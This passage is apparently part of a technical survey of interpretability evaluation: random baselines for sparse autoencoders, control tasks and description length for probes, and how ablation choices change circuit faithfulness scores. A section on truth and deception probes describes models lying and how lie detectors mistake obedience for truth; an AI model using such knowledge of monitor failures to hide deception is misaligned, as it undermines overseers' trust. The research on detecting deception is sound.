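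They attribute the baselines' success at sparse probing to the size of the dictionary. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, and with so many to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The causal editing results are harder to interpret outside layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 19, and in Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, the soft-frozen decoders 0.51 to 0.52 and the other baselines 0.48 to 0.50. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the chosen fact but would always leave the others alone. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. These close scores are therefore weak evidence about random directions, because even the trained SAEs barely did better than an edit that changes nothing.

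### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder gives the closest match on two of the three tests, and it is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8a + 0.6b

where a is the random starting direction and b is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose b freely. If b is a feature that the model uses, the latent's cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the latent has learned a great deal about the feature.

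Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen latent reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out close alignment but not a similarity of 0.6.

Their stricter versions address the objection better. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 leaves a learned component of about 0.31. Explained variance then fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Restricting learning much more tightly therefore made little difference to the two practical scores. However, 0.31 is still about 15 times the similarity expected by chance.

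The frozen decoder's directions stay fixed during training, but those used in the main results still reflect some information about the model. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they favour the directions in which activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly from the whole space, the sparse probing score fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a high sparse probing score doesn't require learned directions.

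Like Heap and colleagues, they narrowed their conclusion between versions. In the February abstract, they concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the later one, they say that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they describe the revised paper as a critique of how SAEs are evaluated rather than a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

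### What each baseline can rule out

Randomizing the model and randomizing the SAE test different explanations for a good result. Suppose an SAE has a latent that seems to detect sarcasm. If an SAE trained on a randomized model has a latent that does this equally well, the first latent is not evidence that the original model learned anything about sarcasm, because the words in the input alone were enough to produce it.

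If the random model has no such latent, the latent depends on something the trained model learned. But the SAE may not have been needed to find it, because a trained model's activations could contain so much information about sarcasm that many arbitrary directions would pick up some of it.

If a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a latent that detects sarcasm, applying a random dictionary to the same model tests whether training the SAE helped find it. If a latent in the random dictionary detects sarcasm equally well, the information is in the activations, but training the SAE gave no advantage in finding it. If the trained SAE does better, its learned directions are useful. They might still reflect patterns in the text rather than something the model learned, since an SAE trained on a model with random weights can also learn directions for common words.

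An SAE should therefore outperform both baselines before researchers claim that it has found a learned concept. Neither baseline can show that the model uses the concept. Showing that requires changing the latent and measuring the effect on the model's output. The results of both comparisons also depend on which score researchers use. On the same SAEs, Heap and colleagues found little difference in average auto-interpretability scores but a clear difference in entropy.

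### Use in 2026

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) applies the random-model baseline to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. SAEs trained on the random copy could get high auto-interpretability scores, as Heap and colleagues would predict, but retraining with different random starting values did not produce the same latents. This comparison, reported in an appendix, supports the paper's main proposal to judge latents by whether they reappear across training runs.

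The researchers trained 96 SAEs on the same data from the trained GPT-2. In the SAE they examined, about 45 per cent of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the others, and 8 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Among latents with good auto-interpretability scores, 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring", such as "Tor" at the start of a word, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones. Removing stable latents harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. Reappearance is therefore more informative than a good description, although a stable latent can represent only a common word.

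*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the effect of supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on example answers. As a control, the paper replaced the SAE's encoder with 32,768 random directions, about 50 of them active at a time, to match the trained SAE. The random version also detected the effect, so the paper changed its claim and does not call the effect an "SAE signature". It tried only one random dictionary, and it notes that this control cannot check the names it gives to the latents that changed.

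Trained SAEs can also clearly beat the baseline. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE latents to check predictions about clinical trials, compared these latents with random directions and single neurons. For each attribute of a trial, it picked the best latent on half of the trials and scored it on the other half, so a latent could not score well merely because it matched the first half by chance. The SAE's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.18 higher than that of random directions and 0.26 higher than that of neurons. On a harder test of the latents' names, the SAE kept a clear advantage for latents used to predict whether a trial would be completed. Its advantage was weaker for latents used to predict how many people a trial would enrol, and there the difference from neurons was not statistically significant.

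The outcome may also depend on how long the SAE is trained. Korznikov and colleagues found that reconstruction levelled off after about 5 per cent of training, when most of the directions were still close to their random starting points. They took this as a sign that SAEs reconstruct well without learning new directions. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, listed by ICML in 2026, suggests that the directions simply take longer to learn. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), when SAEs from different runs were no more similar than random dictionaries. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 2.4 times the random level. On one layer of Pythia-410M, it eventually reached more than four times that level. An SAE that looks no better than random may therefore have stopped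 training too early, and its reconstruction error would not reveal this.

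## Control tasks for probes and other trained methods

As with sparse autoencoders, a probe's own training can account for part of a good score. Suppose a probe uses a language model's activations to label each word's part of speech with 97 per cent accuracy. The activations may represent parts of speech, or they may only identify the word, while the probe has learned from its training examples that "dog" is a noun and "ate" is a verb. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

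### Building a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang built a control task (a task with random labels) as follows:

1. For every distinct word in the text, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, with common labels more likely than rare ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe on these labels, using the same activations, architecture and settings as for the real task.
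4. Measure both probes' accuracy on new sentences and subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

For example, in a four-word vocabulary, the random draw might make "the" a verb, "dogs" a determiner, and "run" and "ended" nouns.

| Sentence | Real labels | Control labels |
|---|---|---|
| the dogs run | determiner, noun, verb | verb, determiner, noun |
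| the run ended | determiner, noun, verb | verb, noun, noun |

In the real task, "run" is a verb in one sentence and a noun in the other, so the probe needs information about the context. In the control task, "run" is always a noun. The labels of three words don't help predict the label of the fourth, so the probe has to memorize each word's label separately.

A control task gives each word a single random label, so that what a probe memorizes still helps on new sentences containing the same words. If each occurrence of a word had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, however much it could memorize.

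### Linear and multilayer probes

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that combine each word with its context. They trained the probes on about 40,000 hand-labelled sentences. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
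| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger multilayer probe are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the multilayer probe is far better at memorizing, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it didn't reduce memorization, while shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced it with almost no loss of accuracy.

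Simple probes can also miss information. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on a harder task, which was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Even after they tuned the multilayer probes for selectivity, these were still more accurate than a simpler probe.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Several earlier studies had found that probes label parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second. A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the first layer and 96.6 per cent on the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer leads in accuracy because it is closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use that as a clue. The difference in selectivity shows that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, but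 doesn't prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

They also tested an untrained network that combined ELMo's word representations at random. A multilayer probe scored 97.1 per cent on this network and 97.0 per cent on ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer.

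### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the labels T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be smaller than H(T | R), so subtracting that error from H(T) gives a lower limit on the information the activations contain about the label. The limit is closer when the probe's error is lower, so weakening a probe to make it more selective gives a worse estimate. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorization should count against a probe,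 since people memorize words when they learn a language.

By their argument, a model's activations cannot contain more information about the labels than the sentence they are computed from. If no two sentences produce the same activations, then BERT's activations would contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself, and a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT.

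Pimentel and colleagues accept that researchers who prefer simple probes may care about how easily a probe can extract the information. They don't define ease of extraction, but recommend that future work do so. Ease of extraction is probably the more useful thing to study in a model, because the model's later layers can also do only limited computation to extract what they need.

Their own control removes the context instead of randomizing the labels. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only 5 of 11 languages, and by at most 9 per cent. So a probe can do well on this task mainly by recognizing words. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is randomized.

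*Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that researchers can game a criterion based only on accuracy or only on simplicity, and it proposes judging probes by the trade-off between the two.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

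In one version of the method, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next block. The code is short if the probe learns the rule from few examples. Random labels make it long, because the probe cannot predict a word's label before it has seen the word.

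| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (per cent) | Code length, real / control (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the control task's random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. A researcher who uses code length therefore has less need to search for a selective probe.

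The two approaches can still rank layers differently. The real labels have the shortest code on the first layer, whereas Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity on the second. These results are compatible because the control labels also need a longer code on the second layer, which confirms that word identity is harder to read there. Which layer "better represents" parts of speech depends on whether the researcher means code length or selectivity.

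A short code isn't proof that the model learned anything, either. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, encoding the labels took 462 thousand bits with the word embeddings and 192 thousand with ELMo's first layer. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above the embeddings with random ones, encoding with the first layer took only 294 thousand. Random mixing of neighbouring words therefore produced more than half of the reduction.

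### Interventions trained on an arbitrary task

Neither selectivity nor code length can show that a model uses the information a probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a property, such as verb tense, with models trained on tasks that did not. When the models learned their word embeddings from scratch, probes found the property about equally well in both groups.

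Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the model's activations. Some methods learn which change to make, and the training itself can then produce an effect, just as it can produce a probe's accuracy. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applied the idea of a control task to one such method, distributed alignment search.

The method uses pairs of sentences that call for different next words. After "The author near the senators", the next word should be "is", and after "The authors near the senators" it should be "are". Distributed alignment search looks for a direction a in the activations that carries this difference. It edits the activations of one sentence using those of the other:

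h_new = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · a) a

The edit changes the activations only along the direction *a*. Training adjusts *a* to make the edited model as likely as possible to continue the first sentence with "are". The score is a log odds-ratio, which measures how far the edit moves the model from "is" towards "are" (0 means no effect).

Arora and colleagues created a control task by replacing the correct next words with arbitrary ones. In a task about gender, for example, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". Nothing in English links a male subject to the word "dog", so a direction that succeeds at this task does so because of the training. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control.

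CausalGym tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 29 grammatical tasks. On the largest model, distributed alignment search scored 9.95, compared with 3.42 for the direction found by a linear probe. Subtracting the scores on control tasks reversed the order, with 2.48 for distributed alignment search and 3.79 for the probe. After this subtraction, the probe scored higher in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

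Arora and colleagues attribute much of the method's raw advantage to its access to the model's outputs during training, which the other methods lacked. The method also found an effect in an untrained one-billion-parameter Pythia model. A large change in output is therefore not enough to show that the model normally uses the direction being tested.

### A nonsense task for circuits

Some methods for finding circuits are trained too. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights were nonzero, hoping this would make their circuits easier to understand. They extracted each circuit with a pruning algorithm that learns which nodes (individual activations inside the model) it can remove while the rest still performs a task. Pruning may therefore assemble a circuit that can do the task instead of finding the one the model uses. Earlier work had found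 that similar techniques could perform well on images even when the network's weights were random.

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main results. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model with the same performance. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

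The researcher then tested the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task. In the real task, the model reads a name and an action and continues with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruned model passed 95 per cent accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for similar performance on the real task. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and there was no reason for the model to learn the nonsense rule.

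Circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the full model. One circuit for the pronoun task relied on an attention head that attends mainly to the name in the full model but attended equally to every word in the pruned model. The circuit still worked without this selective attention because the head's remaining input nodes were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere.

Individual nodes also changed roles. One node distinguished questions from statements in a pruned model, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question or a statement.

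The clearest evidence came from prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name.

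The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required performance. Many of the resulting circuits assigned almost no probability to the correct pronoun when the genders matched, which suggests they used the wrong name. A reader who saw only such a circuit would mispredict the model's behaviour on new prompts.

Part of the explanation is that transformers rescale their activations before producing an output. Removing most nodes makes the activations smaller, and the rescaling amplifies the few contributions that remain. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Their answers on same-gender prompts improved in the larger of two models but got worse in the smaller one, so fixing the scale isn't a complete solution. The researcher had also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, which usually gives smaller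 circuits. These results are evidence against the pruning algorithm but leave open whether training sparse models is useful.

### Control tasks in recent probing papers

Some recent papers still use Hewitt and Liang's original control. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each word a random part of speech, as they did. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measures selectivity throughout the training of two language models. For two properties that describe a word's place in the grammatical structure of its sentence, selectivity rose steadily during training but was negative at every stage. The paper's explanation is that these properties depend more on context than on the word, so a probe can memorize random labels for words more easily than it can learn the real ones. A negative score therefore doesn't mean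 that the activations lack the property.

Other papers cite Hewitt and Liang but give each example its own random label or shuffle the existing labels. Barez and colleagues also describe a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". Randomizing labels example by example removes the main point of the test, because the labels a probe memorizes no longer help it on new examples. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) acknowledges that its control stays at chance by construction and doesn't measure what the probe can memorize. In one comparison between two points in a model, accuracy rose by 26.71 percentage points and selectivity by 26.70, so selectivity added almost no information.

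In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels also stayed at baseline accuracy. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question a random answer from A to D and presents the result as a check on the probe's capacity. If it scored the control on held-out questions, as it did the real task, memorizing the training answers could not have improved the probe's score.

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that accuracy was clearly lower on random labels than on real ones in all five of its tasks. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides the gap in accuracy between real and shuffled labels by the control accuracy. Shuffled labels are a useful check on the experiment, since a score above chance would point to a mistake such as test labels leaking into the training data, but a low score is weak evidence about memorization.

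Researchers can adapt the control to new settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. One control therefore gives each position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for each word. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, which is good evidence that they detect more than position.

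Sometimes a different design makes the control unnecessary. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in words, tests its probes only on words that were absent from training, arguing that a probe can't succeed on these words by remembering labels. It also uses the simplest possible linear probe. This reasonably addresses the worry about memorization, but a probe could still learn from a clue that the training and test words share.

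### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers who build probes for truth or deception test them on data unlike the training data more often than they use control tasks. This suits the main risk, that the probe detects something that merely accompanied truth in its training examples, such as whether the model is following instructions. A control task would not reveal this mistake, because the probe would be detecting a real property of the activations and could have high selectivity.

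Testing probes on different data often exposes such mistakes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes generally fail on new tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. It measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Probes from some early layers had an almost perfect AUROC on the original statements but one close to 0 on the negated statements, where they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers did much better.

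High accuracy on familiar data is easy to achieve. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), deception probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Another common check is for false alarms. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces an earlier deception probe and uses 1,000 ordinary responses to set the probe's alarm threshold.

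von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on data designed to separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In one test, the model had to answer a sum in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones, so the false answer was the one that followed the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes scored below chance. The exception had scored well below chance on other tests, so its success here is not evidence that it detects truth.

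One of the probes was trained on almost 130,000 responses. It scored about 0.90 at detecting falsehoods from role-played characters such as conspiracy theorists, but only 0.03 on the brackets test. The large training set therefore didn't enable the probe to distinguish truth from obedience.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included examples in which the model had been told to answer incorrectly. It scored 1.00 on all three of their tests for such confusions, which is unsurprising because they designed its training data for this purpose. Its score of 0.98 on the role-played characters is better evidence. They still expect other confusions to remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe was almost perfect on the three tests but scored only 0.17 when true and false answers both followed the same character's instructions.

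A probe can also succeed because the input contains the answer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model's instructions state a secret fact that the model may then lie about. The paper's probe recovers the fact perfectly, but according to the paper, the probe may be reading a retained copy of the instructions.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this problem by comparing a probe with a "floor", the score that a classifier can reach from simple features of the input without using the model. A "ceiling" gives the best score possible from the full input. The result is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

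U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to four well-known studies, setting the ceiling at 1 because its true value was usually unknown. For truth probes, the floor reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on statements comparing two numbers, so high accuracy from probes trained and tested on those statements shows little about the model. But a text classifier trained on the number comparisons did no better than guessing on statements about Spanish translations, where the published probes reached 0.97. A probe's accuracy on a new kind of statement is therefore much stronger evidence about the model than its accuracy on the dataset it was trained on.

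The other studies also gave mixed results. Probes for the locations of places around the world closed 63 to 77 per cent of the gap, but probes for places in New York City did about as well as predictions from the text of the names alone. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, against a floor of 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so Garg concludes that one cannot tell from the scores whether the model represents them.

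## Repeating circuit tests under different kinds of ablation

A circuit's good score, like a probe's, can be partly due to the way it was tested. Researchers test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model, and the score can depend on what they replace the ablated activations with.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed this for the most studied circuit in a language model. Several 2026 papers repeat their tests with a second kind of ablation, and most of the results hold.

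### What each ablation removes

Researchers mainly choose among five kinds of ablation:

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything, including what all prompts have in common |
| Mean | The component's average activation over a reference set of prompts | Whatever varies across that set |
| Resample (also called activation patching) | The component's activation on another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts, which it replaces with the other prompt's version |
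| Noise | The activation that results from adding random noise to the prompt's token embeddings | Details of the prompt, and more of them as the noise grows |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's loss lowest | Everything specific to the prompt, with as little other damage as a constant can do |

For example, a model might read "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and continue with "Mary". Suppose one head's output encodes both that the next word is a name and that the name is Mary. Zero ablation removes all of this information. Mean ablation over similar sentences with other names removes only the information that the name is Mary. Resample ablation from a sentence whose answer is "Nora" also keeps the information that the next word is a name, but it replaces Mary with Nora.

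The reference set matters as much as the averaging. If researchers took the mean over ordinary web text, most of which doesn't call for a name, mean ablation would also remove the information that the prompt calls for one.

Zero is also an arbitrary value, since training does not make it a neutral state for a component. In their 2024 advice on activation patching, Zhang and Nanda warned that zeros and noise can both push a model far from its usual activations. A drop in accuracy may then reflect the strange activations rather than the missing information. Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to normal. Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, also in 2024.

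Removing information can have a very different effect from replacing it. One circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about 33 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. With resample ablation it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit on its own also scored 0 per cent under resample ablation, but far more under mean ablation. The original study aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not to find a complete circuit, so these results do not refute it.

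### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a common scale. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Suppose a unit has the activation a(x) on the prompt shown and a(x′) on its partner. Let m be the midpoint between the two and Δ the difference a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the activation with a value v then gives a dose of

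λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference in activation between the two prompts, and a dose of −1 gives the unit its activation from the other prompt.

If the unit takes the value 1 on the prompt shown and 3 on its partner, the midpoint and the difference are both 2, so a replacement value v gives a dose of 2 − v. Mean ablation at 2 gives a dose of 0, which is neutral, and resampling from the partner gives −1. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2, which pushes the unit past its original value, away from the partner, and doubles the signal it should have removed. If the prompt shown has the value 3 and its partner 1, zero ablation gives −2 and pushes the unit past the partner's value.

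Mean ablation is neutral only if the average falls at the pair's midpoint. If another pair has the values 2.4 and 2.6, replacing 2.4 with the same mean of 2 gives a dose of 5, because the two values are so close together. Mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues. Resampling from an evenly mixed set of prompts gives doses near 1 or −1, with each about equally likely.

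The dose matters because other components respond to it. After an ablation, later components often seem to make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of these components were pushing against the signal all along, and that their contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the ablated unit, and γ is negative for a component that opposes that unit. With own = 1 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1 in the normal model and +1 after a neutral mean ablation. A researcher would conclude that the component had compensated for the ablation, although it had only stopped opposing a signal that was no longer there. At a dose of 2, the same line gives −3, so zero ablation would make the component look harmful.

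In four language models, 68 of 81 later components followed such a line. Lines fitted at three doses predicted results at held-out doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be perfect). But the evidence covers only one task, judging statements true or false, and doses between −1 and 1. The response levelled off beyond full reversal. The formula therefore places zero ablation at exactly 2, but the −3 is an extrapolation. Ahmad and colleagues also conjecture that differences in dose explain why circuit searches depend on the ablation.

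### The indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues identified six choices that together define an ablation test:

- Granularity: the parts of the circuit can be layers, attention heads, single neurons or SAE latents.
- Component: researchers can replace a node's output everywhere, along one edge (its connection to one later component), or along a whole path from input to output.
- Value: this is the choice between zero, mean, resample and noise.
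- Token positions: the ablation can cover every position in the text or only those that the circuit leaves out.
- Direction: researchers can start from the original prompt and destroy information, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore it.
- Set: they can change the circuit itself or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier papers on these choices, and no two papers had made the same six.

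Their main case was the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. Its faithfulness score uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words:

faithfulness = (F_correct − F_wrong) / (M_correct − M_wrong) × 100

M is the full model and F is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Wang and colleagues reported 87 per cent. They used mean ablation on nodes, with the means taken over sentences with three unrelated names, and took account of token positions.

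Miller and colleagues changed these choices and measured the score again. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially, to a median well above 100 per cent at the circuit's own token positions. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating every token position also lowered the score, while averaging over more sentences raised it. Sentences that named the correct person second, as in "John and Mary", scored higher than those that named that person first.

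A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit prefers the correct name more strongly than the full model does, so it departs from the model's behaviour rather than matching it better. This is especially awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, so the edge test matches their claim most closely. The new scores show that the 87 per cent figure depends on the test as well as the circuit, and that other choices might have led the researchers to include different edges. They don't show that the 26 heads are irrelevant to the task.

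Even the order of averaging matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first and then divided:

(2 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 80 per cent

Dividing first and then averaging gives

(2/4 + 2/1) / 2 = (50 + 200) / 2 = 125 per cent

Neither figure shows that the circuit was at half strength on one prompt and double strength on the other. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real data. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Such scores can easily occur when the full model barely prefers one name. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

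Later papers often subtract a baseline, the score ∅ that remains after ablating the whole model:

faithfulness = (F − ∅) / (M − ∅)

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this version, in which faithfulness also depends on the fully ablated model's score, and that score changes with the type of ablation. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 2 and the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is 33 per cent. If resampling instead makes the fully ablated model prefer the wrong answer, with a score of −4, the same circuit score gives 75 per cent.

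### When the ablation defines the question

For most language models, nobody knows which ablation finds the right circuit, so Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiled program instead of training. The purpose of every part is therefore known. One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

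The last output is two divided by five, so the model needs the position of "w", the fifth character. It uses the edge from the input to the second attention layer only to get this position. Resample ablation makes the edge look unnecessary because the replacement value, taken from the fifth character of another input, carries the same position. Zero ablation removes the position and makes the output wrong, so the edge belongs in the circuit.

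Conmy and colleagues had overlooked this difference in an earlier study. They tested three circuit-finding algorithms on X-Proportion and another compiled model, and none recovered the whole circuit. But they scored the algorithms against the circuits needed under zero ablation, while the algorithms searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it. Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the circuits needed under resample ablation and made all three work on edges. Each then recovered the correct circuits perfectly, so the earlier failures had come from a mismatch in the test.

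The same ambiguity applies to the IOI circuit. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, while mean ablation over similar sentences suits those who take that prediction for granted and want to know how the model selects the name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once researchers also specify the ablation and the metric.

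Comparing ablations can therefore serve two purposes. Some claims, such as the claim that one method finds smaller circuits than another, should hold under any ablation, so a second ablation tests their robustness. Other claims are about how a model handles particular information, and the choice of ablation helps define that information. A different result under another ablation may then concern different information and not count against the claim. Researchers could use this reasoning to explain away any bad result, so it is more convincing if the paper states beforehand what information the circuit should handle.

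*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traces how language models come to refuse requests or flatter users by comparing normal activations with corrupted ones. Because the resulting circuit depends on both sets of activations, the paper calls it a "reconstruction circuit" and does not assume that it shows how the behaviour normally arises from the prompt. The paper also does not cap scores at 100 per cent, so readers can see when a circuit overshoots.

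*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses an "operator audit" to measure directly how results depend on the type of ablation. The audit keeps a set of attention heads fixed and compares the effect of removing their output with the effects of patching in two directions, without assuming that a single circuit is correct under every ablation.

### Robustness tests in recent papers

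Most robustness tests in 2026 papers appear in appendices. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) presents a method that found circuits with fewer active edges than competing methods did under mean ablation. The advantage persisted in GPT-2 when the researchers switched to zero ablation. They kept the original ranking of units and changed only the replacement value, so the result supports the circuits' scores but doesn't show that a search using zero ablation would have found the same circuits.

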